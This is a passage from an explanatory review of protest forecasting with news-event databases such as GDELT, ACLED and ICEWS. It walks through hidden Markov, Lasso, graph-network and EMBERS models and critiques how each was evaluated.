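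A forecaster can deal with late additions to the ground truth by waiting a few months before scoring. Using ACLED as an input is more difficult, because the latest weeks always look calmer than they were. If a researcher tests a model on old forecasts with today's version of ACLED, the model gets complete counts that nobody had at the time. Razakason and colleagues could measure the delays only because they had saved each weekly version. ACLED's timestamps change whenever someone edits a record, so they do not show when an event first appeared.

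The Gold Standard Report avoids some of these problems because its coders compiled it specifically to score forecasts. Qiao and colleagues hoped to build a similar list for Asia.

### Forecasting protests or forecasting the news

When a model's inputs and labels both come from GDELT, the model may score well by forecasting news coverage rather than protests. Suppose an election brings foreign reporters to a country, and for six weeks they double the number of articles about protests while the number of protests stays the same. GDELT's counts of demands, accusations and protests would all rise. A model could learn that many accusations one week mean many protest mentions the next, and its forecasts would match GDELT's later counts.

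Using NumMentions makes this worse, because the counts in GDELT's historical files include later mentions. If teachers demand higher pay on Monday and march on Friday, reports of the march can inflate the mention count for Monday's demand, even though the model is supposed to use data only up to Wednesday. Most of Qiao and colleagues' training data came from the historical files.

To find out what a model is forecasting, a researcher could score it against a list of protests from sources that GDELT does not use, such as police records or a local monitoring group. The researcher should also build a second model for comparison that uses only the total volume of news about the country. The balanced accuracies below are invented.

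| Model | Scored against GDELT | Scored against the independent list, if the event model forecasts coverage | Scored against the independent list, if it forecasts protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| News volume only | 68% | 53% | 53% |
| Event codes | 70% | 54% | 64% |

Scores against GDELT are the same in both cases, but scores against the independent list can distinguish the two cases, provided that the event model also beats a persistence forecast made from that list. ACLED is a weaker substitute for the list because its coders read the news too, although they read more local sources and write only one record for each event.

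The model could also score low against the independent list because the two sources count different events. GDELT's root code 14 includes petitions and hunger strikes, which a list of street demonstrations leaves out. The researcher can check this by retraining the model on the same GDELT inputs with labels from the independent list. If the retrained model forecasts later periods well, GDELT's records contain useful information about real protests, and the problem was the original target.

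If no independent list of protests exists, a researcher can divide the news outlets into two groups and take the inputs from one and the labels from the other. This prevents a single article from contributing to both, as long as copies of the same agency report stay in the same group. A surge of interest across the whole press would still affect both the inputs and the labels.

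## Forecasting protests from the events that precede them

Protests often follow public disputes. On Friday 2 August 2013, Thailand's prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, appealed on television for unity over a bill offering amnesty for political violence. Opponents of the bill rallied in Bangkok, and an opposition spokesman accused Yingluck of risking conflict to clear the ousted prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra. The following Wednesday, about 2,000 demonstrators gathered near parliament.

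Qiao and colleagues base their forecasting model on the assumption that unrest typically develops in five stages: appeal, accusation, refusal, escalation and eruption. GDELT records events but not stages, so a forecaster has to infer the stage from the mix of events in each day's news. Qiao and colleagues also used GDELT to label the weeks of unrest.

### How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between states that nobody can observe directly. It has three sets of probabilities: which state the process starts in, which state it moves to from each state, and what an observer will see in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that tomorrow's state depends only on today's.

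As a simplified example, suppose discontent has two hidden stages, grumbling and mobilising, and a day's news contains either few threats or many. The chance of many threats is 20 per cent on a grumbling day and 70 per cent on a mobilising day. Discontent always starts in the grumbling stage, and once it reaches the mobilising stage it stays there. The daily chance of moving from grumbling to mobilising is 50 per cent in the weeks before unrest and 10 per cent in quiet times.

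A forecaster then observes few threats on the first day and many on each of the next two. The forecaster calculates how likely this sequence is under each model by working forward one day at a time, multiplying the chance of reaching each stage by the chance of that day's news at that stage.

| Day and stage | Unrest model | Quiet model |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, few threats: grumbling | 0.8 | 0.8 |
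| Day 2, many threats: grumbling | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.080 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.144 |
| Day 2, many threats: mobilising | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.280 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
| Day 3, many threats: grumbling | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Day 3, many threats: mobilising | 0.224 | 0.049 |
| **Likelihood of the three days** | **0.232** | **0.075** |

This procedure, called the forward algorithm, avoids listing every possible path through the stages. Five stages over ten days give nearly 10 million possible paths.

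The three days are 3.1 times as likely under the unrest model as under the quiet one. That isn't enough to make unrest probable. If unrest occurs in 12 per cent of weeks, quiet weeks are 7.3 times as common, and the chance of unrest after seeing this evidence is about 30 per cent. Whether to raise an alarm depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If correct forecasts cost nothing, the rule is to raise an alarm when:

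likelihood under unrest model ÷ likelihood under quiet model > (cost of false alarm ÷ cost of miss) × (chance of quiet ÷ chance of unrest)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the right-hand side is 7.3 and the forecaster does not raise an alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side falls to 0.73 and the same three days justify an alarm.

### The model for Southeast Asia

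Qiao and colleagues built two such models for each of five countries, one trained on runs of days before weeks of unrest and the other on runs before quiet weeks. The models take seven inputs for each day. Five are the shares of all event mentions that fall under the root codes for demands, disapproval, rejections, threats and protests (10 to 14), which correspond to the five stages. The other two are the day's mean tone and mean Goldstein score.

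Because the inputs are continuous numbers, the model describes their distribution in each stage with a mixture of three bell-shaped curves. The Baum–Welch algorithm fits all the model's settings by repeating two steps. It uses the current settings to estimate how probable each stage was on each day, then adjusts the settings to make the observed data more likely. It stops when the fit no longer improves. This may not be the best possible fit, so the starting values matter.

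The models have many parameters for the amount of data. Even with the simplest kind of bell curve, each has 244, and the unrest model was fitted to 78 to 95 weeks of unrest, depending on the country.

The researchers chose three other settings by tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on nine-tenths of the data and tests it on the rest. The combination with the highest average balanced accuracy was ten days of input, a lead time of one day, and a threshold of 6. The threshold applies to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the model raises an alarm only when the ten days of input are at least 400 times as likely under the unrest model as under the quiet model.

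That threshold is hard to reconcile with the rule for weighing false alarms against misses. At a base rate of 12 per cent, it would be right only if a false alarm were about 55 times as bad as a miss, whereas Qiao and colleagues suggest that a miss might be much worse. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to unrest and quiet periods, so the best threshold for two well-fitted models would be a ratio of 1. The much higher value suggests that the ratio is heavily biased towards unrest. Tuning the threshold can correct the yes-or-no forecasts, but the ratio itself is not a reliable estimate of the odds of unrest.

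### Do events follow the five stages?

The starting values for Thailand came from putting its records in chronological order and counting how often each event type followed another. The resulting percentages are a rough test of the stages.

| Event type (stage) | Next: demand | Next: disapprove | Next: reject | Next: threaten | Next: protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (appeal) | 27.8 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
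| Disapprove (accusation) | 10.0 | 57.6 | 15.4 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Reject (refusal) | 10.4 | 34.0 | 33.5 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Threaten (escalation) | 11.2 | 35.1 | 11.8 | 28.1 | 13.9 |
| Protest (eruption) | 11.5 | 33.6 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 34.0 |
| *Share of all five types* | *12.6* | *45.9* | *17.5* | *11.7* | *12.4* |

Qiao and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that each type of event is most often followed by itself and next most often by a neighbouring stage. Demands, rejections and threats are all followed most often by disapproval, because disapproval is so common. After a protest, the neighbouring stage, escalation, is the least common next event.

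A comparison with the bottom row gives the idea more support. Events do repeat. After a protest, 34 per cent of the next records are also protests, though protests make up only 12 per cent of these records overall. When the type changes, it also moves to the next stage more often than the overall shares would predict. Leaving aside threats that follow threats, 19.3 per cent of the records after a threat are protests. Protests make up 14.0 per cent of all the records that aren't threats, so the step from threat to protest is 38 per cent more common than expected. The step from rejection to threat is 27 per cent more common than expected, and the two earlier steps are 10 to 12 per cent more common.

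The evidence therefore suggests a weak tendency towards escalation, strongest just before a protest. Part of this tendency may result from how GDELT records events. It dates events only to the day, so the order of two events on the same day may mean nothing. An article about a march that was announced and then held can also produce records of both a threat and a protest.

### Scores in five countries

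The training data ran from April 2001 to December 2013 and the test data from January 2014 to February 2016. The main comparison model was logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The last column of the table shows how much balanced accuracy would rise if a model correctly predicted one more of the unrest weeks.

| Country | Markov models | Logistic regression | Gap (points) | Unrest weeks in test (of 112) | Effect of one more hit (points) |
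|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 86.1% | 67.8% | 18.3 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Indonesia | 70.5% | 60.0% | 10.5 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Philippines | 69.7% | 65.3% | 4.4 | 9 | 5.6 |
| Malaysia | 68.3% | 59.1% | 9.2 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Cambodia | 69.4% | 64.9% | 4.5 | 7 | 7.1 |

One more hit for logistic regression would have erased the Markov models' lead in Cambodia and the Philippines, and two more would have erased it in Indonesia and Malaysia. The lead is large only in Thailand, and recall there is still uncertain, because a model that catches 10 of 12 unrest weeks could have a true recall anywhere between about 52 and 98 per cent.

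These calculations assume that the researchers scored whole weeks. That is doubtful, because no whole number of correct forecasts out of 112 gives 86.1 per cent for Thailand or 69.4 per cent for Cambodia. The researchers may instead have scored every overlapping seven-day period, which would give nearly 800 cases. But that would not make the results much more reliable, because a single wave of protest would count as many positive cases.

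The Markov models performed better in all five countries. If the two methods were equally good and the countries independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. The Markov models also had a larger area under the ROC curve in every country, so their advantage does not depend on a lucky choice of threshold.

But the comparison doesn't show that the stages are responsible. The Markov models received each event type's share of the news, along with tone and Goldstein scores. Logistic regression received only the total mentions of each type over the ten days. These totals rise with the volume of news, so a weight suited to 2005 would be badly wrong in 2015. A fair test would give logistic regression the same seven inputs. A second test would shuffle the ten days in each run before training and testing the Markov models. If their scores hardly changed, the order of events would add little to the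 forecasts.

The study also lacks a persistence baseline. Its simplest comparison predicts unrest at random, at the historical rate, so it scores close to 50 per cent. One of the seven inputs is the share of protests, and the forecast begins only a day after the inputs end, so the Markov models could score well by detecting unrest that was already under way. This may explain Thailand's high score, since a long political crisis had begun there in 2013 and led to a coup in May 2014, early in the test period. Qiao and colleagues suggest instead that the models had more unrest to learn from in Thailand. But Thailand had 95 unrest weeks in the training data and Cambodia had 88, so this can explain little of the difference between their scores.

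The target makes it even harder to tell a warning of a protest from a report of one. It resembles the target in Kallus's *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data* (2014), which defines a significant protest as one that gets much more same-day mainstream coverage than is usual for the country. GDELT's historical mention counts include later coverage, so they can't be restricted to the same day.

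Scores generally fell as the researchers extended the lead time from one day to ten, and one day was usually best. The main scores are therefore for the easiest forecast they tried. They chose the lead time by cross-validation, which is odd because the person who needs the warning should decide how early it must come. For Thailand, ten days of input worked best at a one-day lead, but 30 days worked best at every longer lead time. The other countries showed no consistent pattern.

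Even the one-day forecasts would produce many false alarms. If the models were equally good at recognising weeks with unrest and weeks without it, Cambodia's score would mean about five hits and 32 false alarms in 112 weeks, so seven alarms in eight would be wrong. Thailand, which had more unrest and a better score, would have about 10 hits and 14 false alarms.

### A larger test in Bolivia

Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, ran a more demanding test by forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia, using local news instead of GDELT. They made forecasts for 1,762 days and retrained their models at each step using only the information then available. Protesters blocked major roads on roughly 40 per cent of days, so a single correct forecast would hardly affect the result. They checked the forecasts against official road records, which do not depend on press coverage.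 They also gave several of the rival methods the same inputs as the fullest version of their model.

Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti's preferred model, which combined weekly and annual cycles with a numerical representation of each day's headlines, had an AUC of 0.677 one day ahead. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.220, where lower is better. The cycles alone scored 0.247. A constant forecast of 40 per cent would score about 0.24, so the cycles alone were no help and the full model's advantage over a constant forecast was about 8 per cent. Still, the improvement was statistically significant at all seven lead times, which is good evidence that headlines contain some advance information.

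### Adding duration and interaction

Qiao, Zhang and Deng (2020) proposed a successor to the original Markov models in *Learning Evolutionary Stages with Hidden Semi-Markov Model for Predicting Social Unrest Events* to address two weaknesses. They point out that the earlier inputs ignored how participants interact, and that the model handled the length of each stage only indirectly.

The problem with length comes from the Markov assumption, which always makes shorter stages more likely than longer ones. If a stage has an 80 per cent chance of continuing each day, it lasts five days on average, but its most likely length is one day (20 per cent), followed by two days (16 per cent). Real negotiations may well take about a week and rarely end overnight. A hidden semi-Markov model gives each state a variable duration, during which it produces a number of observations (Yu, 2009, *Hidden semi-Markov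 models*). The researcher can then give a negotiation stage a distribution that peaks at seven days.

The 2020 model represents interaction by treating events as links between actors and searching for small patterns of links that recur often. It then counts how many times each pattern appears, much as a simple text classifier counts words. For example, a government's rejection of a union's demand, followed by the union's threat against the government, would form one pattern. The 2017 inputs would include the rejection and the threat, but not that they involved the same two parties.

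The new method beat the ordinary Markov model by 5.3 to 16.8 per cent across the same five countries, and logistic regression by 11.2 to 43.6 per cent. If these are relative gains, as in the 2017 paper, the smallest would raise a score of 69.4 per cent by less than four points, or about half of one correctly forecast week in a test with seven unrest weeks. The larger gains are more convincing, but the overall figures do not separate the effect of the durations from that of the interaction patterns. GDELT often leaves one party to an event blank, so the patterns may well work better in countries whose actors are well represented in its dictionaries.

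### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks can use the links between events without a researcher deciding which patterns to count. A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, and the network gives each node a list of numbers, or vector. It updates the vector by combining it with those of the node's neighbours:

new vector = σ(W₀ × own vector + sum over link types *r* of W*ᵣ* × average of neighbours' vectors)

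Training sets the weights W, and σ is a simple function that lets the network represent more than weighted sums. After one update, a node's vector contains information about its neighbours, and after two, about their neighbours as well.

*Learning Dynamic Context Graphs for Predicting Social Events* links words from earlier event documents in a graph, so its forecasts can use details that event codes omit. Deng and Ning describe Glean, a model that combines a graph of words with a graph of events and forecasts several types of event at once, including civil unrest.

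*Civil Unrest Event Forecasting Using Graphical and Sequential Neural Networks* (Chen and Wang, 2021) forecasts demonstrations in Hong Kong from GDELT records alone. It represents each event as a node linked to nodes for its date, type, location and participants' countries and roles. A march by students would link to the same student node as every other event involving students. The model updates a vector for each node, so that each date's vector summarises that day's events. Another layer detects patterns across seven days at a time, and an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps, turns 20 days of vectors into a forecast.

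The target was a day with a major demonstration, defined as one with at least ten mentions. On the last 300 days of 2020, the model had these scores:

| Lead time | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 75% | 85% | 0.80 |
| 2 days | 77% | 86% | 0.81 |
| 3 days | 75% | 88% | 0.81 |

An LSTM that received only daily counts of each event type had an F1 of about 0.72. Adding the seven-day layer raised this to about 0.77, and then adding the graph raised it by about another 0.04. The graph helped only in combination with the seven-day layer, because adding it to the plain counts alone lowered the score.

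How impressive these scores are depends on how many of the 300 days had a major demonstration. If 68 per cent did, a rule that always predicted one would also have an F1 of 0.81. The share could be that high, because Hong Kong had small demonstrations almost every day and ten mentions is not many. Balanced accuracy or a comparison with persistence would show whether the forecasts are better than a simple rule.

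The model also seems to rely more on regular patterns in protest activity than on precursors. Its scores do not fall as the lead time increases from one to three days, although a chain of events that leads to a protest should be easier to recognise as the protest gets closer. Chen and Wang also found a peak in recall at a lead time of seven days, which they attribute to the weekly cycle of planned gatherings. A rule that copied the outcome from the same day of the previous week would capture much of that cycle and be a useful benchmark.

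In another experiment, the researchers added events between Hong Kong and mainland China, the United States or Britain. Recall rose and precision fell slightly. Adding British events raised recall the most, even though there were the fewest of them, and the researchers suggest close ties since the colonial period as a reason. Another possible reason is that GDELT tends to assign Hong Kong protests to the United Kingdom, so some of the "British" events may have been Hong Kong's own protests.

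### Rare unrest in US counties

In 2018 Galla and Burke used GDELT's news articles to forecast major unrest in US states and counties. They tried to predict events on Wikipedia's list of civil unrest in the United States, and their inputs included the volume of news with negative sentiment. They used neural networks, random forests and boosting, the last two of which combine many decision trees.

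One study found that negative coverage grew after the death of Sandra Bland, a Black woman who died in a Texas jail in 2015, and after similar incidents that led to major unrest. This is weak evidence that growing negative coverage signals coming unrest, because it also follows many deaths and scandals that nobody protests. A forecaster needs to know how the incidents that lead to unrest differ from those that don't.

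Accuracy is also a nearly meaningless measure for county-level forecasts. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so even if major unrest occurred in 100 county-weeks a year, a model that always predicted calm would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Do protests spread from place to place?

The models above forecast protests in each place from events that concern that place. Protests elsewhere might also help predict them, if unrest spreads in a regular way. *The small-world network of global protests* (Ferreira, Hong and colleagues, 2021) looked for connections between protests in different places, using GDELT data from 1979 to 2020 and ICEWS data from 1995 to 2020.

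They divided the globe into 65,612 hexagons of about 7,800 square kilometres, large enough to contain most major cities. For each year, they listed the days on which each hexagon had at least one protest record. They then drew links in four steps:

1. Replace each protest day with a peak that fades over about a week on either side, and average the peaks into a curve for the year.
2. Measure the distance between two hexagons' curves, which is small if their protests fell at similar times.
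3. Scatter both sets of protest days at random through the year and measure the distance again, 1,000 times.
4. Link the hexagons if the real distance is smaller than 99 per cent of the random ones.

Both datasets produced a "small-world" network, in which two neighbours of a hexagon are often linked to each other and only a few steps separate any two hexagons. The average number of steps fell over the years. A few hubs, mostly large cities and capitals, had many links. Of the 120 best-connected hexagons in each dataset, 56 were the same. Ferreira and colleagues consider this structure consistent with protests spreading quickly around the world through the hubs, and suggest that forecasters could use the network. They also stress that protests occurring at similar times are not evidence that one caused the other.

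Many of the links in the networks could be due to chance. The test links about 1 per cent of unrelated pairs by accident, and the finished networks contained only 1.4 to 2.3 per cent of all possible links, so accidental links could make up between 43 and 71 per cent of the total. The researchers' statistical check shows that some links are very probably real, but it does not identify which ones.

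Accidental links also readily produce short paths. In a random network, the average number of steps is roughly ln(*n*) ÷ ln(*k*), where *n* is the number of nodes and *k* the average number of links per node. If 2 per cent of possible links exist, a network of 500 hexagons has a *k* of 10 and an average path of 2.7 steps, while a network of 5,000 has a *k* of 100 and an average path of 1.8. GDELT's network had around 500 hexagons until 1996 and grew sharply in 2005 and 2006, so its paths would have become shorter even if protests had never spread. Growth in the number of hexagons cannot explain the trend in ICEWS, where that number stayed fairly stable.

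Random links would not produce so many triangles, but triangles arise easily whenever links represent similarity. If the protests in A and B fall at similar times, and so do those in B and C, the timing in A and C can't be very different. The seven-day fade may also have added triangles. Ferreira and colleagues chose it partly because it kept the network from breaking into pieces, and they could not test alternatives because computing some 260 billion distances for GDELT was too demanding.

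Shared news coverage could produce the same links as spreading protests. Suppose two provincial towns have small protests every week, which the international press usually ignores. An agency sends a reporter to the region in March and October, and the reporter writes about both towns each time. GDELT has protest records for both towns in those months and none in between. Their curves match almost perfectly, and random shuffles rarely match as closely. The method therefore links the towns, although their protests were steady and unrelated.

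GDELT's duplicate records add to the problem. If the software places different versions of an agency report in different hexagons, the method could link a protest to itself. Researchers who work with the articles can remove some of these copies. *Investigating Forecasting Capabilities of Narrative Networks on Emerging Stories* (2026) collected articles through GDELT on protests in Canada and Iran and compared their full text to merge syndicated copies. Event records contain no article text, so they can't be checked this way. Ferreira and colleagues excluded the point at zero latitude and longitude, where records with no location end up, but kept the records that GDELT places at country centres.

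GDELT and ICEWS rely on similar news, so their agreement does not rule out shared coverage. The random shuffles do not rule it out either, because they scatter protest days evenly through the year. Real protests and news reports vary with weekends, public holidays and elections, so two unrelated cities that always have protests on 1 May and before elections will look more alike than their shuffled versions. A stricter test would move protest days only among dates with similar worldwide totals of protest records. It could also repeat the analysis with ACLED, or take the two places' records from separate groups of news outlets.

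The links would need further work before they could improve a forecast. They have no direction, so a link between Cairo and Tunis does not show which city's protests came first. Each year's network also uses data from the whole year, so a forecast for June 2015 could safely use only the network for 2014 or earlier. The forecaster would then have to test whether adding protests in linked places improves a model that already includes recent protests in the target location and the worldwide level of protest coverage.

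## Forecasting protests from GDELT combined with other data

Organisers announce marches on Facebook, people complain about prices on Twitter, and currencies may fall when investors expect trouble. A forecaster who already has data from these sources needs to know whether adding GDELT's records improves the forecast.

Korkmaz and colleagues combined seven kinds of data to forecast whether a nationwide protest would occur the next day in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Paraguay or Venezuela. They had 669 days of data, from November 2012 to August 2014, and scored their forecasts against the hand-coded Gold Standard Report.

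| Source | Inputs | Daily measure |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 962 | Count of each protest-related keyword |
| News sites | 962 | Count of each keyword |
| Blogs | 962 | Count of each keyword |
| GDELT | 60 | Number of events, mean tone and mean Goldstein score for each of the 20 root codes |
| ICEWS | 40 | Number of events and mean intensity for each root code |
| Tor | 1 | Requests to the network, which hides users' identity and location |
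| Exchange rate | 1 | Local currency against the dollar |
| **Total** | **2,988** | |

Political scientists and regional experts compiled the keywords, which include *protesta*, *salir a la calle* ("take to the streets") and the names of politicians. A tweet or article counted only if it contained at least three keywords.

GDELT supplied 2 per cent of the inputs. A third of those were mean Goldstein scores, which could hardly have helped, since protests always score between −6.5 and −7.5.

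Korkmaz and colleagues wanted to forecast the first day of large protests that spanned several cities, and selected events whose participants the coders had classed as "general population". In Brazil, such events occurred on about four days in five. New nationwide protests are unlikely to start that often, so the target probably included many smaller events with mixed crowds.

### How Lasso selects inputs

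The model is a logistic regression with one weight per input. With 2,988 inputs and only 300 to 400 days of training data, an ordinary regression could fit every training day perfectly even if the inputs were random numbers, and its forecasts for new days would then be worthless.

Lasso (Least Absolute Shrinkage and Selection Operator) prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights. The computer looks for the weights that minimise:

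error on the training days + λ × sum of the absolute values of the weights

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those inputs from the model. In the simplest case, a linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, Lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.3, a weight of −0.35 becomes −0.15, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0. A larger λ removes more inputs. Korkmaz and colleagues chose λ by tenfold cross-validation on the training data.

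Lasso can discard useful inputs when several contain the same information. Suppose GDELT's protest count and the count of the word *protesta* in news reports rise and fall together. Lasso will tend to keep whichever fits the training days slightly better and drop the other. The model had 2,886 keyword counts and only 20 GDELT event counts, so one of the keywords could easily fit better by luck. A GDELT count missing from the final model may still be a reasonable predictor by itself, but it adds little to the keywords.

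### What the model selected

Most of the inputs with the largest positive weights were keywords. The exchange rate was among the top inputs only for Brazil, and Tor only for Venezuela. The only event-database input among them was GDELT's count of "fight" events (root code 19), for Argentina. The two event databases supplied 100 inputs in each of six countries, and a single top input out of 600 is weak evidence that fighting predicts protests in Argentina.

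Because most of the protests concerned government policy, Korkmaz and colleagues were surprised that the event databases did not give a particularly strong signal. In *Multi-source models for civil unrest forecasting*, Korkmaz, Cadena and colleagues (2016) tested the value of each source by removing it. They again found social media and news more informative than the event databases, although social media also made the scores more variable.

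This result may partly reflect the place and period studied. GDELT had not yet introduced machine translation, so it missed much of the Spanish and Portuguese news that the keyword counts covered directly. GDELT also switched from its historical files to a much broader live feed on 1 April 2013, five months into the data. If the switch made the daily counts jump, it would have obscured any steady relationship between the counts and protests. GDELT might have been more useful in a model that used each event type's share of all records.

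The examples that favour the other sources are also weaker evidence than they look. In January 2014 the word *racismo* became more frequent in Brazilian news a few days before a protest against racism in the capital, but with nearly 3,000 series, some will rise before a protest by chance. The Brazilian exchange rate began to climb at about the same time as the mass protests of June 2013, so the climb may have been a response to the unrest rather than an early sign of it.

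### Always answering "yes"

The model's average F1 scores ranged from 0.68 in Colombia to 0.95 in Brazil, but the protests were common, which made high scores easier to reach.

A rule that always predicts a protest has a precision equal to the base rate, *p*, and an F1 of 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). The table applies this formula to the average number of protest days in Korkmaz and colleagues' 30-day test periods.

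| Country | Protest days in 30 | F1 of always "yes" | F1 of the Lasso model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 12.95 | 0.60 | 0.69 | +0.09 |
| Brazil | 23.68 | 0.88 | 0.95 | +0.07 |
| Colombia | 14.17 | 0.64 | 0.70 | +0.06 |
| Mexico | 22.08 | 0.85 | 0.87 | +0.02 |
| Venezuela | 21.00 | 0.82 | 0.83 | +0.01 |
| Paraguay | 17.17 | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.01 |

These calculations use averages, so they slightly overstate the rule's F1. For example, the rule would have an F1 of 0.50 in a period with 10 protest days and 0.80 in one with 20, an average of 0.65, but calculating F1 from the average of 15 protest days gives 0.67. Averaging does not distort precision, which leads to the same conclusion. In Paraguay, both the model and the rule had a precision of 57 per cent. In Venezuela, the model had 71 per cent and the rule 70 per cent.

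The researchers' method of turning probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts also raised the model's scores. For each test period, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test days themselves. A forecaster could not do this, because it requires knowing in advance which days had protests.

With this choice, even a useless model can match the rule, because a threshold below all its probabilities produces "yes" every day. Such a model can often beat the rule by luck. If Argentina has 13 protest days in a 30-day period and a model assigns probabilities at random, there is a 57 per cent chance that the day with the lowest probability is a quiet one. In that case, a threshold just above that day's probability removes one false alarm and raises F1 from 0.605 to 0.619. Otherwise, the researcher can keep the lower threshold, and F1 stays at 0.605. Some of the gains in Argentina and Colombia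 could have come from this kind of luck.

The best evidence that the model had learned something comes from Brazil, where its precision was 91 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the rule, and it missed almost no protests. It therefore correctly identified about four of the six quiet days in an average test period, which would rarely happen with random probabilities.

In five of the six countries, Korkmaz and colleagues' model had a higher average F1 than persistence, less variable scores, or both. But persistence is a weak baseline where protests are common. If protests occur independently on 79 per cent of days, persistence has an F1 of 0.79, while always predicting a protest gives 0.88. Persistence also has no threshold to adjust after the fact.

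### EMBERS, a system that made real forecasts

The model was part of EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates), which a team led by Virginia Tech built for IARPA, the agency that funds research for US intelligence. From November 2012, EMBERS automatically emailed its forecasts to IARPA, and MITRE scored them each month against the Gold Standard Report. EMBERS therefore could not benefit from thresholds chosen afterwards or data that arrived late.

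*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that sent about 40 alerts a day for ten Latin American countries. Each alert gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability. The system combined five models, only one of which used GDELT.

| Model | Data | Method | Quality score (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, Twitter, Facebook | Finds calls to protest that mention a future date | 2.76 |
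| Volume-based | News, blogs, Twitter, exchange rates, Tor, ICEWS, GDELT | Lasso regression on daily totals | 2.88 |
| Dynamic query expansion | Twitter | Starts with words such as "protest" and adds words that occur with them | 2.97 |
| Cascades | Twitter | Measures how a topic spreads between users | 3.00 |
| Baseline | Gold Standard Report | Repeats frequent combinations of place, group, reason and weekday | 3.00 |

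The quality scores are for one month and cover only the alerts that matched an event. The volume-based model scored lower than the baseline overall. In the six countries where both issued alerts, the model scored higher in Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela and lower in Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay. It forecast protests for whole countries, so EMBERS probably filled in the city, group and reason from past events. The model's quality score is therefore a poor measure of the value of GDELT's records.

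### How close did an alert have to be?

A warning's quality score includes up to one point each for the date, place, reason and group. For example, on 3 March 2013 EMBERS forecast a non-violent protest over employment and wages by people in education, in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March. MITRE recorded a non-violent protest over housing, also by people in education, in Matinhos on 8 March.

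| Part of the alert | Difference from the event | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Group | None | 1.00 |
| Reason | Wrong issue, but correctly non-violent | 0.66 |
| Date | 2 days | 0.71 |
| Place | 84.5 km | 0.72 |
| **Total** | | **3.09** |

An alert could therefore score more than 3 even if its city, date and issue were all wrong. The alert's lead time was six days because EMBERS counted to 9 March, the day a newspaper reported the protest. The protest took place five days after the alert. Under this definition, an alert sent after a protest but before the first report still had a positive lead time.

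EMBERS's precision and recall are even harder to interpret, because an alert could match any event in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. Mexico had 4,454 events in 669 days, so an alert there had about 100 possible matches. A stricter version also required the alert's location to be within 300 kilometres of the event's. Each event could match only one alert, and a program chose the pairs that gave the highest total quality.

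With so many possible matches, the scores depended largely on how many alerts EMBERS sent. When alerts outnumbered events, nearly every event had a match and recall was high, and when there were fewer alerts than events, nearly every alert had a match and precision was high. In the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe, either precision or recall was 100 per cent in seven of the ten countries. Brazil's recall of 100 per cent and precision of 45 per cent imply that EMBERS sent about 2.2 alerts for every event there.

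Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, in *EMBERS at 4 years*, compare the system's results with IARPA's targets.

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
| Quality score | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |

Comparing EMBERS with a base-rate model is more informative. The model issued alerts according to how often events had occurred in the previous three months and was scored under the same generous matching rules. EMBERS's average quality score was about 0.4 points higher, and about 1.0 higher when matches had to be within 300 kilometres. In 2013 it also produced almost twice as many alerts that were correct in every detail. EMBERS clearly added information about place and timing beyond what recent event rates provided.

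### Which sources did EMBERS need?

Muthiah and colleagues removed whole groups of sources and measured the effect.

| Sources removed | Quality score | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

News and blogs provided most of the early warning, while social media helped EMBERS catch more events but also caused many false alarms. These percentages may not apply to the system in normal operation, because if removing social media raised precision by 79 per cent, precision must have started at 56 per cent or less, well below the figures for months 24 and 36.

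Muthiah and colleagues do not report a test in which they removed only GDELT. Attinà and colleagues ran such a test on a model of deaths in armed conflict, and the forecasts for most countries improved slightly. Their unusual weights for GDELT's event classes may partly explain this result.

The successes and failures of EMBERS suggest why news text was more useful than event records. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues report in *Planned Protest Modeling in News and Social Media* that where protest is legal, organisers plan or announce more than 75 per cent of protests in advance. Software that reads "teachers will march to the ministry next Saturday" can forecast the day and place. GDELT should code the same sentence as a threat to protest. Its event record has no field for the planned date, so a forecaster who sees only the record knows that a protest is more likely but not when it will happen.

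The planned-protest model produced about 68 per cent of EMBERS's alerts during Brazil's mass protests of June 2013. EMBERS missed the start of the protests, which a rise in bus fares had set off, but forecast their later increase and many of the cities involved.

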